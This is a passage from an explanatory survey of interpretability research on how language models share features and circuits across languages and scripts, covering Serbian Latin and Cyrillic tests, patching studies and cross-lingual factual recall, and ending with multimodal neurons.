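The language features also respond to context, not only to the form of individual words. Deng and colleagues took short sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French or Korean noun on its own hardly activated the Spanish feature of Gemma 2 2B. After the opening of a Spanish sentence, the same noun activated it noticeably, though less than a Spanish noun did, and the feature for the noun's own language became weaker. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The researchers suggest that the difference between French and Korean may be due to French's similarity to Spanish, but French also shares an alphabet with Spanish, unlike Korean, which could also explain it.

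## Tests that change the script but not the sentence

Researchers can test the effect of script alone with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Fixed rules convert one script into the other without loss, so *Beograd* (Belgrade) becomes *Београд*. Comparing French with Korean cannot isolate this effect, because the two languages also differ in vocabulary and grammar.

A Serbian sentence can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script with the same wording and meaning. A tokenizer treats the letters of the two scripts as different characters, even where they look identical, so the words in the two versions share no tokens. A feature that tracks meaning should respond to both versions, while one that fires on particular strings should respond to only one.

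### Thirty sentences in five sizes of Gemma

Karne published a first version of this test in March 2026, in *One Language, Two Scripts*. The test uses 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all 7 to 13 words long in English. Google Translate produced the Serbian text in Cyrillic, a deterministic conversion produced the Latin version, and a language model reviewed the translations. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and compared the features active at the last token in three or four layers of each model.

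Averaged over all models and layers, the same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58. When the sentence was also paraphrased in the second script, the overlap fell to 0.47. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts overlapped by 0.28, and unrelated Serbian and English sentences by 0.19. The difference between the last two figures suggests that some features respond to Serbian as a language, in either script.

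Karne considers whether the model might have memorised pairs of matching texts. A sentence in Latin letters and its paraphrase in Cyrillic would rarely have appeared together in training, yet their features overlap well above the baseline. This is evidence against memorisation of whole sentences, but the model may still have learned word-by-word equivalences between the scripts, which could also apply to any words the paraphrase keeps.

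The averages hide a strong effect of model size:

| Pair of Serbian sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, a sentence shares barely more features with its transliteration than with an unrelated sentence. In the largest, the difference in overlap is 0.44. Karne's main finding, that changing the script alters the active features less than paraphrasing does, holds only in models with at least 4 billion parameters. At 1 billion, the two changes have about the same effect, and at 270 million, changing the script has the larger effect.

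The overlap for paraphrases in the other script hardly changes with model size. Karne suggests that larger models match content across scripts better but are also more sensitive to word choice, and that these two effects cancel out. However, the baseline overlap for unrelated text halves over the same range, so the margin above it grows from 0.07 to 0.26, and larger models distinguish the paraphrases from unrelated text much more clearly.

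### Changing one property at a time

The second study, from June, supplied the label checks and most of the baselines described earlier. Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of news, children's books and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and each version is paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases. Native speakers checked them and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones, 9% of the Russian and 4% of the English.

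The factorial design compares pairs of texts that differ in chosen properties while the others stay fixed. The overlaps below are means over all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. The last column converts each overlap into the approximate share of one text's active features that are also active on the other, assuming both texts activate the same number of features.

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Features in common |
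|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and the content | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

Changing the script therefore replaces roughly one in six active features. We should expect some replacement even in a model that represents meaning perfectly, because it also has to represent which script the text is in.

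The language comparison is harder to interpret than the script comparison because a translation changes nearly every word as well as the language, and the 0.50 reflects both changes. Serbian and Russian are also closely related and have many similar words, so a more distant pair might overlap less.

Karne plots the script comparison against a baseline of unrelated Serbian and Russian sentences in Cyrillic, which share a script but not a language. Since both texts in the script comparison are Serbian, a more suitable control would be two unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. The March study includes this control, and its value for the 27-billion-parameter model is 0.21. The two studies use different dictionaries, but the script comparison's 0.73 is so much higher that the choice of baseline hardly matters here.

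Script overlap stays high through most of the network and drops sharply near the output, while language overlap declines throughout the second half. When script, language and wording all change, the overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne found the same order of effects in smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B. All the overlaps were lower in Llama, where script overlap averaged 0.48.

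### Where single features fail

To see how dependable single features are, Karne measured miss rates for features that had fired on a sentence in both English and Russian and had content labels from Neuronpedia. The table gives the results for other versions of the same sentences in Gemma-3-27B, using labels written by Claude Sonnet:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
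|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The fall in the English rate contributes as much to this ratio as the rise in the Serbian average. Between layers 16 and 53, the English rate halves, while the Serbian average rises by less than half. The Serbian average at layer 53 is also about twice the Russian rate.

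The difference between the two Serbian scripts is smaller but harder to explain away. It is absent at layer 16, where the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.91 to 1.12, but present by layer 53, where the interval is 1.23 to 1.48. Cyrillic does worse in all six topic groups that Karne examined, including science and travel, so the difference does not seem to come from names of people and places. Testing Serbian paraphrases instead of the original translations changes the miss rates by only a few points.

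Smaller models do worse in Serbian. With labels from Google's Gemini Flash Lite, the average Serbian miss rate at the deepest layer tested was 54% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 33% for the one with 12 billion and 26% for the one with 27 billion. This agrees with the March study, in which larger models shared more features across scripts.

Two of the features that failed each missed one version of a sentence, even though the sentence plainly mentions what the label names. Feature 4430 at layer 40, labeled "mice", fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Feature 2014 in the same layer, labeled "ceremony", missed only the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about large television screens in Rome on which people could watch a ceremony.

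Other misses are harder to interpret. Feature 11478 at layer 31, labeled "emergency preparedness", fired on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners. Something other than emergency preparedness probably activated it. When it didn't fire on the Cyrillic version, the model may have failed to represent something in the sentence, but not necessarily what the label describes.

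### What the miss rates measure

Labels have little influence on these numbers. Karne uses a label only to decide whether a feature enters the test. After that, any failure to fire counts as a miss, regardless of the label. Dropping the label requirement did not significantly change the ratio between the scripts at any layer, and labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio at layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36). The experiment therefore mainly measures how consistently features fire. It also shows that a label such as "mice" does not reveal that the feature is less reliable in Serbian, particularly in Cyrillic.

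The feature selection also favors English and Russian. If Karne had selected features that fire on English and Serbian, Russian would probably have looked worse. The contrast between 7.3% and 30.1% therefore reflects both this bias and any real difference between the languages. Karne used neither Serbian script in the selection, so the 1.35 ratio is more trustworthy.

Reading only the last token can also miss features that activate earlier in the sentence. A feature might activate on the Serbian word for mice in the middle of a sentence but be inactive by the end, and so count as a miss. Differences in word order between English and Serbian could produce such cases, because the relevant word may come earlier in one language than in the other. They cannot explain the gap between the scripts, because the word order is the same in both.

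Karne also points out that a related, more general feature may fire in place of the missing one. For example, a feature for animals might respond to the Cyrillic sentence about mice. The study did not check which features became active instead, so its results don't show whether the content was lost or the dictionary assigned it to a different feature. How strongly such a miss counts against a shared concept depends on how one defines a concept.

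Each layer has its own dictionary, so the 287 features tested at layer 16 and the 555 tested at layer 53 are separate populations. The increase with depth therefore does not show that individual features become less reliable as activity passes through the model.

### Is rare text the reason?

Karne proposes that features are less reliable on forms of text the model has seen less often. In recent versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, the main language is English on 40–45% of pages, Russian on 6–7% and Serbian on 0.2–0.27%. Serbia's internet domain registry estimates that Serbian is about 70% Latin script and 30% Cyrillic. Averaged over the four layers, the miss rate rises as the text gets rarer, from 10.1% for English to 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic.

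The correlation covers only four forms of text, and the selection of features already favours the two most common forms. Common Crawl is also only a stand-in for Gemma's training data. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids the selection problem, but the explanation then rests on one pair of scripts and the estimated 70 to 30 ratio.

Karne's two papers describe the balance between Latin and Cyrillic differently. The March paper states that Serbs use both scripts with "near-equal frequency" in everyday life, and infers that any large training corpus will contain the same concepts in both. The June paper relies on Latin being more common. Both could be true if everyday writing differs from the web. But if the Serbian training text were split evenly between the scripts, how common each script is in Serbian text could not explain why features miss Cyrillic more often.

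The model was trained on a lot of Russian, so Cyrillic letters are not rare in its data. The explanation must therefore concern Serbian words written in Cyrillic. Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own tokens and split rare ones into pieces, and Gemma's uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian in Cyrillic, compared with 2.0 for Serbian in Latin script.

Karne found that the gap in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, so sentence length is unlikely to have caused the overlap results. The test is weaker evidence about the misses. It averages over all layers, whereas the Cyrillic disadvantage is concentrated in the later ones. It also ignores how familiar the tokens are, so unfamiliar fragments might still activate features less reliably.

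Another possible explanation is that models favour Latin script in general. *RomanLens* (2025) used the logit lens to study translation into languages with other scripts. In many of them, though not in Chinese, words in Latin letters appeared in the intermediate layers before words in the native script did. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) found the same when models converted Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek letters. If Gemma has a similar bias, Serbian Cyrillic could be at a disadvantage even if the training data contained equal amounts of Serbian text in each script.

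This resembles the lean towards English in Llama-2's middle layers, and the evidence has the same weakness, because the logit lens can only output tokens. A general preference for Latin script could also come from the training data, which is mostly in that script. Training on more Serbian Cyrillic would still help distinguish the two explanations, since it should remove the gap if the cause is the frequency of Serbian text in each script, but leave some of it if the cause is a general preference for Latin script.

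### Why the scripts separate in later layers

Work by Gurgurov and colleagues also helps explain why the Cyrillic disadvantage grows with depth. They compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in native script with the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions became less similar from layer to layer, and a simple classifier became much better at telling them apart. Information about the script must be present from the start, because the tokens differ, but it becomes easier for the classifier to find in deeper layers.

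They then computed the average difference in activity between the scripts at each layer and used it to steer the model. When they added this difference while the model was answering a Hindi question written in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script, it answered in Latin letters and largely preserved the content. Subtracting the difference had the reverse effect on prompts in Latin letters. A direction computed from both Hindi and Arabic also switched the model from Cyrillic, Greek or Thai script to Latin in most cases. The model thus seems to represent script at least partly separately from content, which fits the high overlap between the two versions of a Serbian sentence.

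The researchers traced the choice of output script to a few attention heads, the individual units of an attention layer. They ran the model on a sentence in Devanagari, saved the activity of five heads, most of them in late layers, and inserted it while the model processed the same sentence in Latin letters. When they did this for every token the model generated, the output switched to Devanagari in every case. Replacing the activity of five randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

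These results suggest that the late layers prepare the next token in a particular script. Karne reads features at the last token, where this happens, so preparing the output may affect whether a content feature fires there. Karne mentions a similar possibility, that deeper layers specialise in particular surface forms, but does not test it. If preparing the output does have this effect, the higher miss rate at layer 53 would partly reflect what late layers do, and would be weaker evidence of how the model understands the sentence in its middle layers.

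### The conflict with romanized text

A study of other languages seems to contradict the Serbian results. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared text in its native script with the same text romanized by software, that is, written in Latin letters. The languages included Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean. The study examined single neurons and dictionary features in four Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The overlap between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3. Romanized text had almost no overlap with English, so the Latin alphabet alone did not make the models treat it as English.

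The figures measure different things. Karne compares all the features that are active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues compare only those that mark a language. They first select features that fire in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of its tokens. They then keep only the ones that fire mainly in one or a few languages. A feature for mice could not qualify, because most sentences are not about mice.

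The low overlap therefore means that a model uses different features to mark Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters. It does not show whether the features for the content are shared. A model could keep 84% of its active features when the script changes, as in the Serbian test, and still replace nearly all the features that mark the language. The selection can also exaggerate differences, since a feature that fires in 98% of the native examples and 97% of the romanized ones may be selected for one script but not the other.

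Verma and colleagues took the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that marked only native-script Hindi and replaced their activity on Hindi text with their average activity on English text. The model often switched from Hindi to fluent English. The same replacement on neurons that marked both native and romanized text changed the model's prediction error by only about 5%. The script-specific neurons seem to help determine which language the model writes, as one would expect of language markers.

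The romanized text may also have been unfamiliar to the models. Karne argues that romanization is largely synthetic and rare in training data, so a romanization test changes how natural the text is as well as its script. Serbian readers, by contrast, regularly encounter both scripts. If features become less reliable on rare text, they should degrade more on software-romanized Hindi or Korean than on Serbian Cyrillic.

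Verma and colleagues argue that a lack of training data is not enough to explain their result. They had the models translate native and romanized text into English and scored how closely the translations matched reference sentences. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 on Russian in Cyrillic and 0.67 on romanized Russian, so it could clearly translate the romanized version. Yet the overlap for this model averaged only about 0.25 across languages.

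The argument is strong for Russian but weaker elsewhere. Romanizing the text lowered the same model's translation score from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi, and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. A model that can barely translate romanized Japanese is unlikely to represent it like ordinary Japanese. The overlap was also higher in the larger model, at 0.25 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama compared with about 0.11 in the 1-billion one, and the score for romanized Hindi was 0.42 compared with 0.14. We would expect this if familiarity explained part of the difference, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

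Karne's description of romanization as synthetic does not fit Hindi and Arabic, which Gurgurov and colleagues chose because many people write them in Latin letters. These people spell informally, whereas the software that Verma and colleagues used follows a fixed scheme. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the scripts diverge with depth even for these widely used forms, but they compared overall activity and did not count shared features. Applying Karne's overlap measure to Hindi as people type it in Latin letters would show whether the Serbian result depends on both scripts being in regular use.

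## Whether the model uses what its languages share

A feature can fire in every language but have little influence on the answer in some of them, as the antonym task for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild a model's activity, not its answers, so its dictionary may contain directions that don't affect later layers, or affect them only in some languages. To find out whether a model uses what its languages share, researchers have to change its activity and compare the effects in each language.

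### Removing, pushing and copying activity

Ablation removes a component's contribution. If the model then gets worse at choosing plural verbs in Spanish, it was probably relying on that component. The component may still matter if performance doesn't change, because other components can compensate for its loss. Setting activity to zero can also make the model perform worse simply by putting it in a state it never normally enters. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts.

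If steering a feature changes the output in the expected way, later layers respond to that feature. They may not respond to it at its normal strength, however, because steering often requires values well above any that occur naturally.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose one sentence has a singular subject and should continue with "has", while a second has a plural subject and should continue with "have". Researchers save a component's activity from the first run, insert it into the second, and measure how far the model's preference moves towards "has". A large shift means the component carries information about grammatical number. The inserted values come from real text, so they are not unnaturally large. When the two runs are in different languages, patching also tests whether one language's activity can replace the other's.

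Patching thousands of components one at a time takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is the component's activity in the original run, $a'$ is its activity in the other run, and $m$ is the score of interest. The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the rate at which the score changes with $a$. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant between $a$ and $a'$, so it can be wrong for large changes.

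### Number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammar in two open models. Llama-3-8B was trained on text that is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B was built to support 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's middle layer. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 dictionary features that most influenced each classifier.

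These lists overlapped by up to 50% across languages. For two lists of 32, that means about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

The researchers called a feature multilingual if it appeared on the lists of at least two languages. When they ablated all of these in Llama-3-8B, the classifiers' accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the quarter of features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the effect. Some loss was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the classifiers. It is more informative that the classifiers relied mainly on multilingual features rather than on those from a single language's list. Even this comparison may be biased towards multilingual features, because the researchers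 trained the dictionaries mostly on English text, which does little to produce features specific to another language, such as Turkish.

The ablation also doesn't show whether the model's later layers use these features. The classifiers are the researchers' tools and not part of the model, so the result shows only that the information is available in the same features across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a classifier had no similar effect on the text the model wrote.

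In their steering experiment, the researchers set one multilingual feature to a multiple of its highest natural activity while Llama-3-8B translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They then used the classifiers to check whether the translation's grammar had changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing a single feature was often enough to make the intended change and rarely altered other grammatical properties, though for some concepts one feature was often not enough.

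On more natural sentences, some interventions failed and others produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the intervention for each concept and language. This weakens the claim that a feature plays the same role in every language, although the strengths may have differed because the model gives the original wording a higher probability in some languages than in others.

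### Shared parts for shared grammar

In an earlier study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on English sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. One attention head in layer 13 mattered most, and its outputs varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural at the other. A neuron in the same layer takes this signal as input and promotes plural verbs when its activity is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

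Patching on Spanish sentences identified the same head. When the researchers added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting it switched plural verbs to singular. Apart from the verbs, the model's top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the model.

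The same design appeared in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference on Spanish sentences with plural subjects but only weakened it on those with singular subjects. English and Spanish are also fairly closely related and both mark number on the verb, which makes them an easy pair.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a harder pair, English and Chinese, in *The Same But Different*. They gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and recorded how often each attention head contributed strongly. The English pattern correlated at 0.72 with the Chinese pattern and at 0.48 with the pattern for an unrelated English task, so part of the similarity comes from heads that are useful for many tasks. Path patching, which traces effects from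 one component to the next, confirmed that largely the same heads did the same jobs in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the remaining one.

The researchers also compared an English-only model with a Chinese-only one and found that both follow nearly the same sequence of steps. These models can't share components, because they were trained separately. Similar circuits for two languages are therefore not enough to show sharing. The BLOOM result is stronger evidence because BLOOM uses the same heads for both languages.

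Their second task required a past-tense verb. English marks the tense, as in "walked", while Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, another small model, the heads that copy the verb were active in both languages, but a head that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. The model gave the expected Chinese verb as its top answer only 26% of the time, so the findings about the Chinese circuit are less certain than those about the English one.

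In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 29 languages and five model families. They patched each attention head on prompts requiring a verb's present-tense form and compared which heads mattered in each language. The patterns were most similar among languages that change the verb to match its subject. English was more similar to these languages in the third person singular, the only present-tense form in which it adds an ending, as in "speaks". This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that models share components where languages require the same operation.

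However, their main comparison does not separate heads that promote the correct form from heads that suppress it, so a head that did one in Spanish and the other in Russian would count as a match. Heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages did divide their attention similarly among the subject pronoun, the verb and the other words. The researchers also moved activity only between prompts in the same language, so they did not test whether the signals are interchangeable across languages.

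### Separating a concept from its language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama-2-7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and, in a separate prompt, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the activity at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

Patching at the end of the prompt changed nothing up to layer 11, and the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layers 12 to 16, it gave *limone* (Italian for "lemon"), and in later layers it gave *libro* (Italian for "book"). The result from layers 12 to 16 is the important one because only the language changed. The model seems to select the output language before it brings in the concept. When the researchers patched at the word to be translated instead, they got the reverse result, the Chinese word for "book".

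These swaps leave two explanations open. The model might represent concepts separately from languages, or it might represent "book in German" as a unit and translate that unit into Chinese. To decide between them, the researchers averaged the activity for one concept across five prompts, each with a different pair of languages. If concept and language are separate, the activity for a concept in language $\ell_i$ is a sum of two parts, $z_C + z_{\ell_i}$, and the average over $k$ languages is

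$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the concept but blurs the language-specific parts together. If the model represented "book in German" as one inseparable unit, it could not translate the average.

The model translated the average better than the activity from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages. One of the five input words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, which may have contributed to the improvement. A related experiment avoided this problem by averaging over prompts that contained no English. The researchers inserted this average into an English prompt for a definition, and the model described the concept about as well as when they asked for the definition directly. The translation result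 also held in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B.

This is strong evidence that the model can use activity from one language to represent a concept in another. It does not show that the shared concept is language-neutral, because averaging would also work if the model turned all five words into something close to English. The test also covers only simple concepts, most of them easy to picture. The researchers mention *Waldeinsamkeit*, a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as an example of the kind of concept they did not test.

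### The parts that drive answers and the parts that stay the same

So far, the parts that languages share also seem to affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found a case where being shared and affecting the output do not go together. They studied how Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models learn a task from a few examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Earlier work had found that a small set of attention heads drives this ability. The sum of their outputs, called a function vector, can make a model carry out the task on a new prompt.

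The researchers wrote prompts for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used activation patching to rank every attention head by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer. They also ranked the heads with a similarity score, which measured how similar a head's outputs were for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

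The two rankings had almost nothing in common. In all four models, no head was in the top five of both, and at most four were in the top 20 of both. The researchers summed the outputs of the most invariant heads to make what they call concept vectors. They then steered Llama 3.1 70B with both kinds of vector on an ambiguous prompt, where it would normally translate "salty" into French, to see if it would give the antonym "sweet" instead. The table shows the resulting gains in probability, in percentage points:

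| Examples used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments *su* and *dou* begin French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French examples conveys both the antonym relation and the French language, while the concept vector conveys mostly the relation. Across all the tests, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors transferred more reliably when the formats differed. Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples.

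Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations differ from the ones that drive performance. Part of this difference is expected, because multiple-choice and open questions call for different kinds of output, so the heads that produce the output should vary with the format. Patching single heads would also miss a concept that many heads carry jointly, since no single head would change the answer much. The function vectors differed most between open and multiple-choice questions, so the result is weaker evidence against sharing across languages. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models (2025)* reports that function vectors become more invariant when the prompt includes more examples.

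Still, the result limits what researchers can infer from an invariant feature. Amplifying the most invariant parts of a model can change its output even if other parts normally produce that output.

### Facts that do not survive translation

If a model stored facts in shared components and used them equally well in every language, its answers would not depend on the language of the question. *Fair Fact-Checking (2026)* measures this with directional consistency, the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language:

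$$1 - P(\text{other language wrong} \mid \text{English right})$$

This avoids rewarding a model for making the same mistake in both languages, but it still depends on accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time in Korean and its errors are independent of its errors in English, its directional consistency is 80%. Only a higher figure would suggest that the model uses shared knowledge for both languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge (2026)* addresses this problem by comparing consistency separately for pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong, or mixed.

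Recent models still vary in how evenly they perform across languages. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial (2026)*, larger models answered more trivia questions correctly, but several with over 20 billion parameters remained noticeably uneven across six languages. *SWORD (2026)* tests whether models reject false statements about organisations. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo were especially weak at this in Korean and Japanese, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 did not show the same gap.

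These tests can't distinguish a missing fact from one that the model fails to retrieve. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that combine two facts. When asked for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, the model correctly answered Washington in English but answered Toronto in Italian.

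Attribution patching showed that the model used many of the same neurons in different languages, including some for the United States. A shared attention head led to the "America" neurons in English but to the "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the model answered Washington in Italian too. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to access it.

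The intervention supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the model can get from America to Washington in the Italian run, but the researchers supplied America themselves. The model may still have been unable to recall Anna Faris's citizenship in Italian.

Fine-tuning provides further but limited evidence. When the researchers trained only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples, average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised it to 17.6%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on selecting the most important heads. *Paths Not Taken*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a different route, in which models recall facts through a mechanism centred on English and then translate the answer back, so errors could arise even if the languages share the stored fact.

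To separate missing facts from failures to combine them, Kim and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could state both facts in the language being tested. They left the name of the person or thing in English. Llama 3.1 70B then answered 35% of the combined questions correctly in English and 30% to 35% in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The sets of questions differ between languages, but these results suggest that combining facts is hard for this model in any language. Qwen 2.5 72B had a wider gap, with 41% correct in English and 25% to 33% in the other languages.

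Some failures do depend on the language. Llama answered 519 questions correctly in English but not in Korean, although it could state both facts in Korean. For each of the four languages, such cases made up about a tenth of the failures.

The researchers identified 70 attention heads in Llama that help combine the facts in all five languages, and a smaller set specific to each language. Ablating the general heads raised the model's prediction error by 1.68 to 2.07, compared with 0.08 to 0.33 for the language-specific heads. In Qwen, the two effects were closer in size. The language-specific sets barely overlapped, but the method makes this result more likely because it removes the general heads before selecting the specific ones.

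When Llama answered a question correctly only in English, doubling the output of the general heads corrected 37% to 52% of its wrong answers in other languages. Doubling the output of randomly chosen heads corrected about 10%. So the model often had what it needed to answer, and strengthening shared components was enough to produce the right answer. It is unclear why this works. The general heads' outputs were almost equally strong in successful and failed runs, so a weak signal does not explain the failures. The signal may point in a slightly different direction when the model fails, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

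### How far the sameness goes

These studies support different degrees of sameness. The same component may matter in several languages, changing its activity may have the same effect in each, or its activity from one language may serve the same function in another. A stricter standard would require the model to use the component equally well in every language without intervention.

| Study | Grade of sameness | Main limit |
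|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Same components | Small models, two languages |
| Gidi and colleagues | Same components | Comparison ignores direction of effect |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Same effect for some features | Strength needs tuning by language |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Same effect | One model family, two related languages |
| Dumas and colleagues | Interchangeable activity | Simple concepts |
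| Opiełka and colleagues | Same effect for concept vectors | Other components drive the task |
| Sun, Huang and colleagues | Same components, used differently | Intervention supplies the missing step |
| Kim and colleagues | Same components, with similar effects when amplified | Success varies by language |

None of them meets the stricter standard. Dumas and colleagues come closest. They show that the model can use a concept's activity from another language, but not that it does so as reliably on its own. The factual errors show that it often does not, even in languages where it knows the facts.

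## Features that respond to text, images and drawings written as code

Texts in two languages can share names, loanwords or word order, and any of these might make a feature fire on both. A photograph shares none of these with a text, so spelling is an unlikely explanation for a feature that responds to both a photograph of a bridge and the word "bridge". Neuroscientists found brain cells that behave this way long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. OpenAI researchers later found similar units in an image classifier, and also found a way such responses can mislead.

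### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients while they looked at pictures. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients to locate the source of their seizures. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman.

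A patient can look at only a limited number of pictures in one session, so the recordings can't show that the neuron responded only to the actress. They are better evidence that it responded to her in several forms.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports comparable neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI system with one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the two networks together to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. One neuron in the image network responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider".

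The researchers also showed that they could exploit such responses with a typographic attack. When they attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. If the same units respond to an object and to its written name, the name counts as evidence that the object is there. To avoid the mistake, the network must also represent whether the evidence came from text or from the object's appearance, and use that information when it classifies the image.

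A person who sees the apple labelled "iPod" also thinks of an iPod, but does not mistake the apple for one. A unit that responds to both an object and its written name may be part of a concept, but its activity alone does not show whether the object is present or only its name. A photograph that contains legible writing is therefore a poor test of whether a feature responds to images.

### How an image enters a language model

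CLIP only compares images with captions, while a vision-language model writes text about them. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the usual way of building one from an existing language model. A vision encoder, which is often the image half of CLIP, divides the image into small patches and produces a vector $v_i$ for each. A small network called a connector then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for its tokens:

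$$p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$$

The results are called visual tokens. The model receives them in one sequence with the vectors $e_j$ for the words of the prompt:

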